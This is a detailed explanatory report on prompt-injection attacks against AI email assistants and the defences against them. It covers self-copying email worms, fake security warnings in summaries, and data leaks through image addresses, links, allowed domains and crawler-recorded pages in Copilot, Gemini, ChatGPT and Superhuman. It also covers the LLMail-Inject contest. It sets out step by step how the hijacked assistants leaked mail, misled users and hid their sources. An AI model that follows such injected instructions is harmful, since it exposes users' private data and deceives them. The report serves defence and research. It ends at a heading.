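By default, Microsoft 365 blocks automatic forwarding to addresses outside the organisation. The block covers users' inbox rules and forwarding set on the mailbox itself, so it would stop most attempts to set up permanent forwarding to an outside address. It is not designed to stop an agent from writing and sending individual messages to outside addresses, because the server receives each one as a new email, as it would from an employee. Microsoft has a separate control for mail sent through its automation tools, which can add a header to these messages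 so that an administrator can write a rule to block them.

The default also doesn't prevent forwarding to another internal mailbox, which an attacker may already control. MITRE recommends checking forwarding rules regularly and warns that attackers can hide them from Outlook and most administrative tools. After a suspected hijack, the firm should look for new rules as well as checking the sent folder.

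The agent's memory needs checking too. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, an injected email normally loses its influence when the model's context ends, unless the agent saves the text to its memory or settings or passes it to another agent. A false preference saved in memory, such as cc'ing an outside "auditor" on every invoice, would work much like a forwarding rule, although the model would have to carry it out each time.

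### Email that copies itself

An agent that both reads and sends mail can pass an attack on to other agents. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with a mock application. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, then measured how reliably a model would copy a message carrying such an attack. They named their attack Morris II after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988.

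Their first test used an assistant that answered mail automatically. Before each reply, it searched a store of past correspondence for relevant messages and added them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The attack spread in four steps:

1. The attacker sends the assistant an email with an instruction to copy itself, and the assistant stores it with the other mail.
2. Another person writes to the same mailbox, and the search retrieves the attacker's email as background.
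3. The model puts the instruction into its reply, together with addresses and phone numbers from the other retrieved messages.
4. The other person's assistant stores that reply, and can infect the next person who writes.

The attack can therefore lie unused in the mailbox until someone sends a message on a related subject. Cohen and colleagues calculated its chance of spreading with each incoming email as

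propagation = retrieval × copying

Here, retrieval is the share of incoming emails for which the search finds the infected message, and copying is the share of replies that then contain both the instruction and some private data.

The researchers tested Gemini Pro and GPT-4 with 50 real emails from one researcher's account, giving the model 5 to 50 past messages at a time. With 5 to 15 messages, Gemini always copied the instruction, but the search found the infected email only 5 to 10 per cent of the time. With 35 to 50 messages, the search found the infected email at least 65 per cent of the time, but Gemini copied the instruction in no more than 30 per cent of cases. The attack spread best with 20 to 30 messages, when the researchers estimated that it would spread once for every two to five emails received.

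In the second test, the assistant's model classed each email as spam, mail to answer or mail to forward, and picked the recipients. It classed a real Cyber Monday advertisement from the drone maker DJI as spam. The researchers then altered the advertisement's picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The model classed the altered version as mail to forward, and the surrounding program sent it on. Changing the label was enough, because the program forwarded anything labelled that way without the model having to call a tool.

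The researchers needed access to the internal workings of LLaVA, the open model behind the assistant, to make the picture. Attackers don't have that access to the leading closed models, although a picture tuned on one model may sometimes work on another.

Cohen and colleagues built both assistants themselves and ran them on isolated virtual machines. Their figures for the automatic replies come from 250 separate queries, not from an outbreak across many mailboxes, and the models are now several generations old. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), a revised version of the study, reports that each infected assistant compromised 20 others within one to three days, but this result also comes from the researchers' own network of assistants.

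Later work has moved closer to real products. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) showed that instructions in an email's subject line could make Gemini leak the subject of another email in the user's Gmail account, and outlined how an attacker could use this to build a worm. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of 21 incidents, includes ZombieAgent, a self-copying attack on ChatGPT that could arrive in an email or a file. Unlike the automatic-reply version of Morris II, ZombieAgent did not depend on a search happening to retrieve it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) went beyond email with an attack that spread through stored files, making three hops between different agent frameworks without any action by a person.

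In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, an automated attacker it uses in training, had discovered self-copying injections against its models in June. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the simplest example. A user asked an assistant to answer an email from a personal trainer's office and book a session. Hidden text in the email asked for a reply in Spanish with the entire email quoted at the end, supposedly to help a scheduling system. The assistant complied, so its reply carried the same request to the recipient.

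Answering in Spanish does little harm, but an attacker could replace that instruction with a harmful one. The request to quote the email is also less suspicious than an instruction to spread, because mail programs routinely quote earlier messages. In many mailboxes, the software would copy the email into the reply even without that request. The furniture firm's invoice rule also copies the email, since the agent forwards the whole message to accounts. Leaving quoted history out of automatic replies would remove one easy way for the instructions to spread.

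Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tool calls. According to CBINEWS, the vulnerable model in the email example was based on the small GPT-5.4-mini, while a more complicated attack through the chat service Slack worked on the larger GPT-5.5. OpenAI now also trains future models to resist self-copying attacks.

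Whether a self-copying email causes an outbreak depends on how many new agents each infected one compromises before someone cleans it up. If the average stays below one, the attack dies out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* shows why measuring one group of agents at a time can hide the danger. Let *a* be the average number of new infections that an infected agent in group 1 causes within its own group, and *d* the same figure for group 2. Let *b* be the number that it causes from group 1 to group 2, and *c* the number from group 2 back to group 1. If *a* and *d* are both below one, the attack still keeps spreading when

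*b* × *c* > (1 − *a*) × (1 − *d*)

In the review's invented example, *a* is 0.75, *d* is 0.45, *b* is 0.40 and *c* is 0.55. The attack would die out in either group alone. It survives by passing back and forth between them, because the left side comes to 0.22 and the right side to about 0.14. Group 1 could be agents that answer the public, and group 2 could be agents that receive forwarded mail inside companies. If the inside agents could not send mail out, *c* would be zero and the attack would die out.

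### Agents that keep answering each other

Two agents can also fill each other's mailboxes without any attack. Suppose the furniture firm's agent sends a delivery date to a customer whose own agent answers every message with thanks and a polite question. Each reply triggers the other agent. If each takes a minute to answer, they will exchange 1,440 emails in a day, and both owners will pay for the model usage. An attacker could start such a loop deliberately by emailing one agent with the other's address forged in the From line.

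Out-of-office replies created the same problem long before language models. RFC 3834, an internet standard from 2004, sets out conventions to prevent it. An automatic reply should carry a header field called Auto-Submitted, which marks it as not written by a person. Automatic responders should not answer mail marked this way, or messages with an empty return address, which mail servers use for notices of failed delivery. They should also not send the same person the same absence notice again within several days.

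An email agent that sends mail as if it were a person may leave out the Auto-Submitted header field. The receiving agent then cannot reliably tell that the message is automated, particularly since a model words each reply differently. The developer should add the field to every automatic reply and have ordinary software check incoming mail for it before the model runs.

Requiring several days between replies would be too strict for the furniture firm, because a customer may well have a second question about her bench. The firm could instead let the agent send three replies in a thread and leave the next one to an employee.

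## Summaries: false statements and leaks through links and images

An owner who worries about what her agent might send could remove its permission to draft, send and delete, and keep only the morning summary. A stranger could still use the agent to tell her something false. He might also get data out of the mailbox, because the program that displays the summary may contact other computers.

### A warning that Google did not write

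*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025), published in July 2025 by Mozilla's 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI products, describes an attack on Gmail's email summaries. The attacker's email contained an instruction in white, zero-size text. When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email", Gemini ended its summary with a warning that their Gmail password had been compromised and gave a phone number to call. A fraudster answering that number could have asked for the password. The email had no link or attachment for a filter to inspect.

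The hidden instruction was labeled to look as if it came from an administrator. Figueroa thinks this led Gemini to give it priority, though he reports no test without the label. He rated the risk as moderate because spammers could send the message to many people, but each recipient still had to ask for a summary. Gmail now shows summaries above long threads without a request, so that requirement offers less protection.

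Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* reports that its writer also tried the attack and got Gemini to include a link to a phishing site. Google had seen no evidence of criminals using the method.

Google described its safeguards in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), four weeks before the 0DIN report, although Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) presents them as a response to that report. Some of the safeguards were not fully in place that July, according to a Dark Reading report cited in TechRepublic's *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini's Email Summaries*. The attack therefore doesn't show how the complete set would have performed.

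Two of the safeguards apply to Gemini's finished answer. Gemini does not display images from outside addresses, and it replaces suspicious links with a removal notice. Neither safeguard would remove a phone number. Figueroa suggests scanning summaries for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language. This would have caught the fake warning, but it would also flag a real customer's request for a call back. A narrower check could flag only phone numbers that are in the message's code but not in the text the recipient sees, though it would miss a fake warning in the visible text.

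### Wrong amounts and missing messages

A careful reader may question a request to call an unfamiliar number but probably won't question an ordinary-looking invoice amount. In Gibney's August 2026 test at Forcepoint, hidden text gave every summary a false amount and date. The text described the visible email as a superseded draft and its own figures as the authoritative record. It also told the model not to mention the draft or the notice.

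The model followed the instruction. All ten summaries of the clean email named a particular person, and none of the ten summaries of the altered email did. Gibney set these criteria before the runs, so he could not pick the most striking differences afterwards. The recipient's only clue in the email itself was extra white space above the sign-off. The test combined hidden text with an instruction, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the result.

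Gibney recommends checking the model's output against the source. For invoices, ordinary software could do part of this by checking that every amount and date in the summary also appears in the visible text of the email. The false 46,200 euros would have failed that check. A correct total that the model calculated but that the email doesn't state would also fail, and a real amount attached to the wrong supplier would pass.

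Omissions are harder to notice, because the summary contains no false statement to check. Suppose the furniture firm's timber supplier writes overnight that someone has broken into its mailbox, and asks customers to ignore any new bank details. A fraudster's email in the same batch could try to make the model leave out this warning or put it below the newsletters. The owner could then miss the warning and pay the wrong account.

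Gibney's test used one email at a time, so it didn't measure how often one email can make a summary omit another. But in several data leaks that researchers have demonstrated, a model followed one email's instructions about what to do with the others. The firm could guard against omissions by having ordinary software list the sender and subject of every new message below the summary. If forty messages arrived, the owner would see forty lines, including the supplier's, but she would have to read them, which is part of the work she wanted to avoid.

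### Why readers may believe the assistant

The security company Permiso put fake alerts into summaries from Microsoft's Copilot in early 2026. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* compares three places where a user can ask for an email summary. Outlook's "Summarize" button refused when the injected text was obvious, but was less predictable when the email was longer and more natural. The Copilot chat pane in Outlook was usually more cautious. Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's chat program, was the most likely to write a normal summary and add the attacker's text at the end.

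Most users think of these all as Copilot, so someone who gets a refusal in Outlook may well try again in Teams and believe the answer. Permiso reported the problem, CVE-2026-26133, on 23 January 2026, and Microsoft finished fixing it on 11 March.

Permiso argues that people have learned to distrust alarming emails but not alarming text in a Copilot panel. The panel has a familiar layout and an official tone, and the employer has often approved the tool. Andi Ahmeti, who found the flaw, told eSecurity Planet he was most struck by how much more convincing the text became in the panel (Underhill, 2026, *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*). This is plausible, but Permiso tested Copilot and not its readers, so its work doesn't show how many more people would click.

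A false summary can also mislead people who place no special trust in AI, because they ask for summaries to avoid reading the email. The security consultant John Bambenek told ReversingLabs that users may act on the summary instead of the message. They may then never see what would have made them suspicious in the original, such as an odd sender address.

Summaries that name their sources would restore some of this context. Figueroa recommends visibly separating the assistant's own text from material it took from an email, and letting users see why a line is there. In the Gemini case, the password warning would then have appeared as a claim by an unknown sender.

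As with forwarded mail, ordinary software, not the model, has to record the source. The developer could have the model summarise each message separately and have the software print the sender and subject beside each summary. Even a correct label would not reveal an error like Gibney's false amount, which came from the email that the label would name. The owner would find the mistake only by opening that email.

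### How displaying an image can send data

Many assistants write their answers in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks to format text and insert links and images. To insert an image, the model writes the image's web address. The program that displays the answer, often a browser, then requests the image from that address without asking the user.

A web address can contain more than a location:

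address = server + page + extra data

Websites use the extra part of a web address for things like search terms, and servers commonly record the full address of each request. If a model puts a sentence from a private email in that part of an address on an attacker's server, the attacker can read the sentence in the server's records. This works even if the server sends back a single grey pixel instead of a real picture, or nothing at all.

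Marketing emails have long used a weaker form of the image leak. They include a tiny image with a code for each recipient in its address, which lets the sender see who has opened the message. The sender writes that address before the email goes out, so it can contain only what the sender already knows. But an assistant writes the address after reading the mailbox, so it can include information from the user's other emails.

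Even if an agent can't send mail, the program displaying its answers provides a permitted way to send data out, which is one of the five conditions for a leak. An owner who checks only her agent's tools will overlook this route.

### EchoLeak's route past four safeguards

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found such a leak, which they named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot and reported it to Microsoft. Ravia (2025) gives the finders' account in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Copilot could search an employee's mail, files and chats, but it could not send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public information.

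The attacker sent the employee one email. Later, the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with the company's own documents. Copilot followed the email's instructions, picking out the most sensitive information in its context and writing it into an image address. The employee's browser then requested the image. The attack was zero-click, since the employee only had to use Copilot normally.

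| Stage | Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The email reaches the model | A classifier meant to block injections | The email read like instructions to an employee and never mentioned AI |
| The answer contains an outside link | Software that removed outside links | It recognised the usual Markdown notation but not an alternative one |
| The answer contains an image, so nobody has to click | The same removal software | It missed the alternative notation for images as well |
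| The browser requests the image | A list of domains that images could come from | A Microsoft service on the list would fetch other addresses on request |

Markdown links usually put the address next to the link text, but a writer can also put the address elsewhere and refer to it by a label. The display program displayed both forms correctly, but the software that removed links recognized only the first. A developer can avoid this mismatch by converting the answer to its final form before removing links and images.

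After the third stage the attack still failed, because the browser blocked requests to the attacker's server. Copilot's web page had a Content Security Policy (CSP), a set of rules that tells the browser which domains it may load material from. Its list of allowed image sources had nearly thirty entries. The researchers first found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but it required the victim to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a Teams service that needed no invitation. The browser contacted Teams, which was on the list, and Teams then requested an address on the attacker's server that contained the secret.

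The attacker also had to get his email retrieved in the first place. Search systems of this kind often turn each piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieve the pieces closest to the user's question. A common measure of closeness between vectors **a** and **b** is

cosine similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A short email occupies one point among these vectors and comes up only for questions near that point. Aim's researchers considered spreading copies of the text around by adding random characters and swapping letters for symbols, which a language model can usually read through. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the software that produces such vectors, this lowered the similarity between a text and its altered copy to as little as 0.7. That was less similar than the phrases "Greeting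 card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science".

The researchers didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so they wrote one long email with many sections, each headed as a guide to a common employee question, such as leave or training for new staff. They repeated the instructions in every section. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various subjects, though Ravia gives no retrieval rate. They also asked the reader not to refer to the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer did not name it as a source.

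Ravia calls the underlying problem an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation directed the model to data inside it. The attacker's email could legitimately influence a summary of itself, but it should not have determined what Copilot did with the employee's other documents. A check for this would look at what an instruction refers to, instead of whether it sounds like an attack. However, routine office emails also often refer to data outside themselves, for example by asking a colleague to reply with last month's figures.

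Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none" three days after publication.

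Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US standards institute NIST scored it 7.5 (high). Both judged that it was easy to exploit and could expose a great deal of confidential data. The scores differ because NIST did not accept two of Microsoft's other judgments: that the damage crossed from one security domain into another, and that an attacker could alter some information.

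According to Zenity Labs' *EchoLeak*, researchers had known of the individual techniques for one to two years, and leaking data through a Markdown image dates back to 2023 work on Microsoft's Bing Chat. Zenity credits Aim with first demonstrating a way past Copilot's image filter.

### Permitted domains that store or relay data

A list of allowed domains protects data only if nothing on those domains will store the data for an outsider or pass it on. Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, allowed images from docs.google.com. Google Forms uses the same domain, and anyone can create a form there. It also accepts answers written into a web address, so requesting the address is enough to submit the form.

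PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes how the security company combined these features in an attack. A user asked the assistant to summarise mail from the past hour. One email said that users must be able to give feedback on the search results, and it included the address of the attacker's form. The assistant added the contents of other emails to the address and inserted it as an image. When the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the form, and the attacker could read the emails in the form's responses.

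PromptArmor hid the injected text in white but says the attack would have worked with visible text, because the user never had to open the attacker's email. One answer contained the full text of several emails, and another contained parts of more than forty. Willison (2026) identifies the permission for docs.google.com as the root cause in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on the evening of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features on Monday and issued its first lasting fix on Tuesday. After further reports, it released more fixes, the last on 11 January 2026. PromptArmor published its account the next day. Turning the features off first was somewhat inconvenient for users but ended the exposure within days, whereas Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak.

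The same route worked again that spring in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, after OpenAI extended it to everyday office work. In PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data*, a user asks Codex to sort recent mail, and an email containing injected instructions makes it put the contents of other messages into the address of a Google form. The leaked messages included legal letters and financial plans. PromptArmor reported this to OpenAI on 21 April 2026, and OpenAI had fixed it by the time PromptArmor published its account a month later.

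In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, an attack on Copilot's enterprise search. It began with a click on a Microsoft link whose address contained the attacker's instructions, so the attacker did not need to get the text of an email to the model. Its later stages resembled EchoLeak. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* explains that the browser could load an attacker's image while Copilot's answer was still appearing, and that Microsoft's search engine Bing passed on the request. Bing had also been on the image list that Aim's researchers found a year earlier. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and there were no reports of attackers using it, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*.

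Assistants often show an answer word by word as the model produces it, and SearchLeak is a reason to be careful with this practice. If the software cleans the answer only once it is complete, the browser may already have requested an image. The software can instead hold back anything that might become an image or link until it has been checked. This causes a slight delay.

The safest choice for a summary is to load no outside images, as Google does with Gemini. The owner loses almost nothing, since a summary of a delivery question doesn't need a picture. If a product needs images, Reddy and Gujral suggest sending every image request through a server that accepts only addresses with a valid, short-lived signature. The product's software would sign the addresses of the images it had chosen. The server would reject an address made up by the model because it had no signature, even if it pointed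 to a permitted domain. Reddy and Gujral expect this to stop a leak like EchoLeak, but they did not test it or any of their other proposals.

Neither measure prevents false statements in the summary, such as a wrong invoice amount, because these don't depend on images. An address that the browser won't load automatically may also still work as a link.

### Links that need a click

Before EchoLeak, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had leaked data from Copilot through an ordinary link. *Microsoft Copilot*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, explains that Microsoft had already blocked leaks through images in Bing Chat, so he looked for another method. His email instructed Copilot to search for a second email and write its contents into a link using tag characters, which are invisible copies of letters and digits that fraudsters have also hidden in real mail. The user saw a short, harmless-looking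 address, and clicking it sent the second email's contents to Rehberger's server.

In a demonstration, Copilot followed an email's instruction to search for login codes for Slack, an office chat service. This is only one example, on an older model, but it shows that an assistant that cannot email a code may still reveal it in another way.

Rehberger reported the invisible characters to Microsoft on 17 January 2024, which closed the report as low severity the next day. In February he sent a complete attack that stole sales figures, and Microsoft opened a case. By July the attack no longer worked, and he published it in August. Microsoft did not tell him how it had fixed the flaw, but Copilot had apparently stopped displaying links.

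Permiso's tests in 2026 produced a similar leak. While summarising an email, Copilot looked up the user's recent Teams messages and put what it found into a link supplied by the attacker. The link appeared as a button under a false security alert. A user who clicked it to protect her account would have sent the messages to the attacker.

Showing the whole address instead of a button would reveal an unfamiliar domain. But Rehberger's address would still look harmless unless the program also deleted invisible characters or made them visible. Readers would still have to judge the address themselves, which is hard because many legitimate addresses contain long codes. The full address of an attacker's Google form would reassure them, because it is a real Google address.

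A stricter rule would keep a link in a summary only if the exact URL appears in the email being summarised. The sender wrote that URL before the model ran, so the model can't have added anything to it from the rest of the mailbox. The rule still permits phishing links. It also leaves a very small leak, because if an email contains ten different links, the model can encode one digit by choosing which link to show.

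Removing every link would also prevent this, but the owner would have to open the original email to track a parcel or pay a bill. That might be a good habit anyway, since the original shows who sent the link.

Software may also follow a link before the user does. Many chat programs fetch the linked page to show a preview, and Google's template for the morning summary delivers it as a chat message. If the chat program previews links, a malicious link in the summary may leak data even if the user never clicks it. The firm should test this with the chat program it uses, or switch off previews for messages from the agent.

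### Requests that leave from the provider's servers

A browser's rules apply only to requests the browser makes. Some assistants can open web pages themselves, from the AI provider's servers. These requests don't go through the owner's browser, so a list of permitted image domains doesn't affect them.

The security company Radware demonstrated this in 2025 with Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches many sources and writes a report. A user had connected it to Gmail and asked it to research a topic using mail and the web. The agent followed nearly invisible instructions in one email, collected private data from the mailbox and sent it to the attacker by opening a web address. Radware's *ShadowLeak* stresses that the data left directly from OpenAI's servers. Even a company that monitored all its own computers and network traffic would therefore have had almost no chance of noticing.

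Radware reported ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). OpenAI confirmed the fix on 3 September, according to Ynet's *Israeli firm uncovers ChatGPT vulnerability that leaks data without a click*.

| Attack | What sends the data | What the user does | Control that would block this route |
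|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot link attack (2024) | The user's browser | Clicks a link | Removing links the model has composed |
| EchoLeak (2025) | The browser, then a Microsoft service | Asks Copilot a question | Loading no outside images |
| ShadowLeak (2025) | OpenAI's servers | Asks for research | Restricting which addresses the agent opens |
| Superhuman (2026) | The browser, to a Google form | Asks for a summary | Loading no outside images |

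Superhuman's assistant could also open any web address to answer questions about current events, and PromptArmor found that an injected email could make it open one containing data from the inbox. Removing docs.google.com from the list of allowed image sources would not have prevented this. Google's image blocking did not stop this kind of leak either. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes a leak of a user's saved information and location through the tool Gemini used to open web pages. Google has since fixed the flaw.

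An assistant that only summarises mail rarely needs the web, so its owner can turn browsing off. For agents that need it, OpenAI uses a check based on a web crawler, a program that visits and records public pages. The agent may open an address on its own only if the crawler has already recorded exactly that address. An address the model has just built from private data will not be in the crawler's records.

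Rehberger shows what remains possible in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. An attacker can publish many pages, wait for the crawler to record them, and give each page a meaning, such as a letter of the alphabet. The injected text then tells the agent which pages to open, and the order of the visits spells out the secret. If a secret has *M* possible values and the attacker has *N* pages, the agent needs to make

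requests = log *M* / log *N*, rounded up

A six-digit login code has a million possible values. With ten pages, one for each digit, the attacker needs six requests to learn the code. With a thousand pages, one for each three-digit combination, the attacker needs two.

Rehberger suggests not letting the agent open the same address more than once in a session. This would garble any code with a repeated digit, but the attacker could get around it by publishing a separate set of ten pages for each of the six positions, sixty in all. Limiting the number of requests works better for long texts, because leaking a thousand-letter email at one letter per page would take about a thousand visits, which a provider could easily notice and stop. A login code is too short for such a limit to help, which is another reason to keep these codes away from the model.

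## Filters, markers and training that help the model resist

Blocking images and unfamiliar web addresses limits what a hijacked model can leak. To prevent the hijack itself, developers can mark an email as a stranger's text, scan it for attacks, or train the model to give less weight to instructions inside it. A defence that stops nearly every ready-made attack can still fail against an attacker who knows how it works and keeps trying.

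### Warnings and markers in the prompt

The easiest defence to add is a warning in the system prompt that email is untrusted and must not override the user's task. Another method, the "sandwich", repeats the user's instruction after the email, so that the sender's text isn't the last thing the model reads.

Delimiters are markers placed before and after the email to show the model where the outside text begins and ends. If the markers are always the same, a sender who knows them can type the closing one halfway through a message, and the rest will look as if it isn't part of the email. Developers can prevent this by adding new random characters to the markers for each email.

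Spotlighting makes it easier for the model to recognize where text came from. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three versions: delimiting, marking and encoding. Marking changes the text throughout, so a customer's question might reach the model as "Where^is^my^bench?", with a warning not to follow instructions in text containing carets. Encoding rewrites the email in a code such as Base64, which no longer looks like a sentence but is still readable to a capable model. A weaker model may misread it and give the customer the wrong date.

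*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google's test of marking on emails for Gemini. Software inserted a special token every eight characters in the sender, subject and body, all of which a stranger can write. Summaries stayed mostly as good as before. The researchers found that the defence worked mainly by breaking up the phrases that trigger an injection, so they no longer reached the model as the usual tokens. For the same reason, they expected it to work poorly in some languages.

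That explanation is less reassuring than the intended one. If the model resists because it no longer recognises an attack phrase, it may not have learned to distrust the sender. The markers have little to break up in an attack without stock phrases, such as a forged fault report.

### Classifiers that scan messages

Classifiers such as Microsoft's Prompt Shield are trained on examples to classify text. They can block a suspicious message or just warn the user about it. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to look for injections. It can take more of the context into account, but it adds a model call for every message.

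TaskTracker compares a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, before and after it reads the email. A simple statistical test then estimates whether the email has changed the task. This requires a model whose internals the developer can inspect.

False alarms limit how strict any of these can be. If *b* is the share of messages that are attacks, *r* the share of attacks that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless messages that it flags by mistake, then

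share of alarms that are real = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Suppose one message in 10,000 is an attack, and the classifier catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless mail. It will raise about a hundred false alarms for every attack it catches. An owner who has to release a hundred customers' emails by hand will probably release the attack too.

Customers' emails are also hard to tell from attacks because they are full of instructions. "Please send me a copy of my invoice" is a normal request at the furniture firm, but it is attempted data theft if the invoice belongs to someone else.

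### Training a model to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Real operating systems give full privileges only to trusted code. The paper, which uses an email assistant as its example, proposes a similar ranking for instructions, with the developer's first, then the user's, then any in outside material such as an email. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

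To teach this, they trained GPT-3.5 on invented conflicts, first with examples of good answers and then with feedback that rewarded such answers. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that published methods still stop at three or four levels, don't penalise serious violations more than trivial ones, and don't test every pair of levels. With *k* levels there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so three levels need three kinds of test and five need ten.

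At the furniture firm, even a well-trained ranking would leave gaps. Emails from the firm's regular bookkeeper and from a stranger rank equally, because both are outside material. The ranking also helps only when instructions conflict. A customer's request that the agent copy in her husband contradicts nothing the owner has said, and a forged fault report doesn't openly contradict the owner either.

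The ranking also depends on the software around the model correctly labeling each piece of text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that training makes a wrong label more dangerous, because the model has learned to give privileged text more influence. It cites ChatInject, an attack that forges these labels inside a tool's output. A developer can also mislabel an email by pasting it into the same message as the owner's rule, which gives the stranger's words the user's label. It is safer to pass the email as a tool's output and delete anything in it that imitates a label.

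### Microsoft's contest with an email assistant

Microsoft tested all these approaches in LLMail-Inject, a public contest to hijack a simulated email assistant. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 entrants made 461,640 submissions in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates left 208,095 different attacks.

Each submission was one email. A simulated user then asked the assistant for a summary or put a question to it, and the assistant could read mail and send it. The attacker had to make it send a fixed confirmation to a fixed address, which the user had never asked for. There were four scenarios:

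1. The assistant summarised two emails, the second of them the attacker's.
2. It summarised ten, with the attacker's in the middle.
3. It answered a question about a project, and the attacker's email had to be among the ten that its search retrieved.
4. It answered a question about a budget, and the attacker also had to get it to send out a profit forecast from another email.

The contestants faced a text classifier (Prompt Shield), TaskTracker, an LLM judge, spotlighting, or all four at once. The organisers set the detectors to flag fewer than 5 per cent of harmless messages. The assistant ran on either Phi-3-medium, an open model from Microsoft, or GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained to give some instructions priority over others.

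Contestants couldn't see the assistant's answers, but they learned which steps each submission had completed, such as avoiding detection or calling the right tool. They also knew how each defence worked and faced no penalty for failed attempts. A stranger writing to the furniture firm would normally know less, although an agent that replies to strangers reveals some of this information.

### What got through

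In the first phase, about 3,000 of 371,000 submissions, or less than 1 per cent, passed every step. The total includes early drafts and experiments by people who later succeeded, so the low rate doesn't show that the defences were strong. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also measured the share of teams that eventually beat each defence. The table gives this share for the profit forecast scenario on GPT-4o-mini. The other two columns cover the whole first phase.

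| Defence | Teams that eventually beat it | Average attempts before a successful team's first success | Attacks caught in a later replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | Not reported | Not applicable |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All together | 16.6% | Not reported | Not reported |

The LLM judge caught 99.4 per cent of the attacks that had made the assistant call its sending tool, yet nearly a third of the teams that attacked it in this scenario got past it. The first figure comes from a replay that included attacks written to beat other defences, and the judge caught many of those attacks easily. The teams' success rate is the better guide for an owner whose attacker knows which defence she uses.

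Combining defences helped. Together, a text classifier, two versions of TaskTracker and the judge caught 99.8 per cent of 25,323 attacks, which leaves about fifty. But defences tend to miss some of the same messages. If their mistakes were independent,

share missed by both = *m*₁ × *m*₂

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the shares that each misses alone. The classifier missed 39.6 per cent and the older TaskTracker 23.9 per cent, so together they should have missed 9.5 per cent. They missed 11 per cent.

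Attacks that evaded detection were also less effective, because wording strong enough to influence the model often made the attack easier to detect. The assistant called the sending tool in about 19 per cent of the submissions that a defence detected, but in only 4 per cent of those that went undetected.

One successful email was written as a chatty note to a colleague. It asked for a confirmation, said the writer's boss was shouting about it, and promised pizza and beer in return. Other teams imitated the special markers that open a user's turn, so that the model would mistake part of the email for a new request. In the second phase, the organisers removed such markers, blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks and improved several defences.

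The text classifier did worse against the second phase's attacks. Its original version caught 42.5 per cent of them and an updated one 48.7 per cent, while the judge still caught 96.5 per cent. No submission beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences on. This is the contest's best result for the defenders, but the organisers made so many changes at once that it doesn't show which one was responsible.

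GPT-4o-mini was hardest to hijack in the scenario with only two emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues think that training a model to rank instructions may work less well in long contexts, though the attacker's email was also in a different position in that scenario. This is another reason to have the model read each message separately when it prepares the furniture firm's morning summary.

Almost no attack succeeded against Phi-3 with spotlighting in the longer scenarios. This doesn't necessarily show that the model resisted the attacks, since it may have failed to process the altered text, including any malicious instructions in it.

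### Newer models and old attacks

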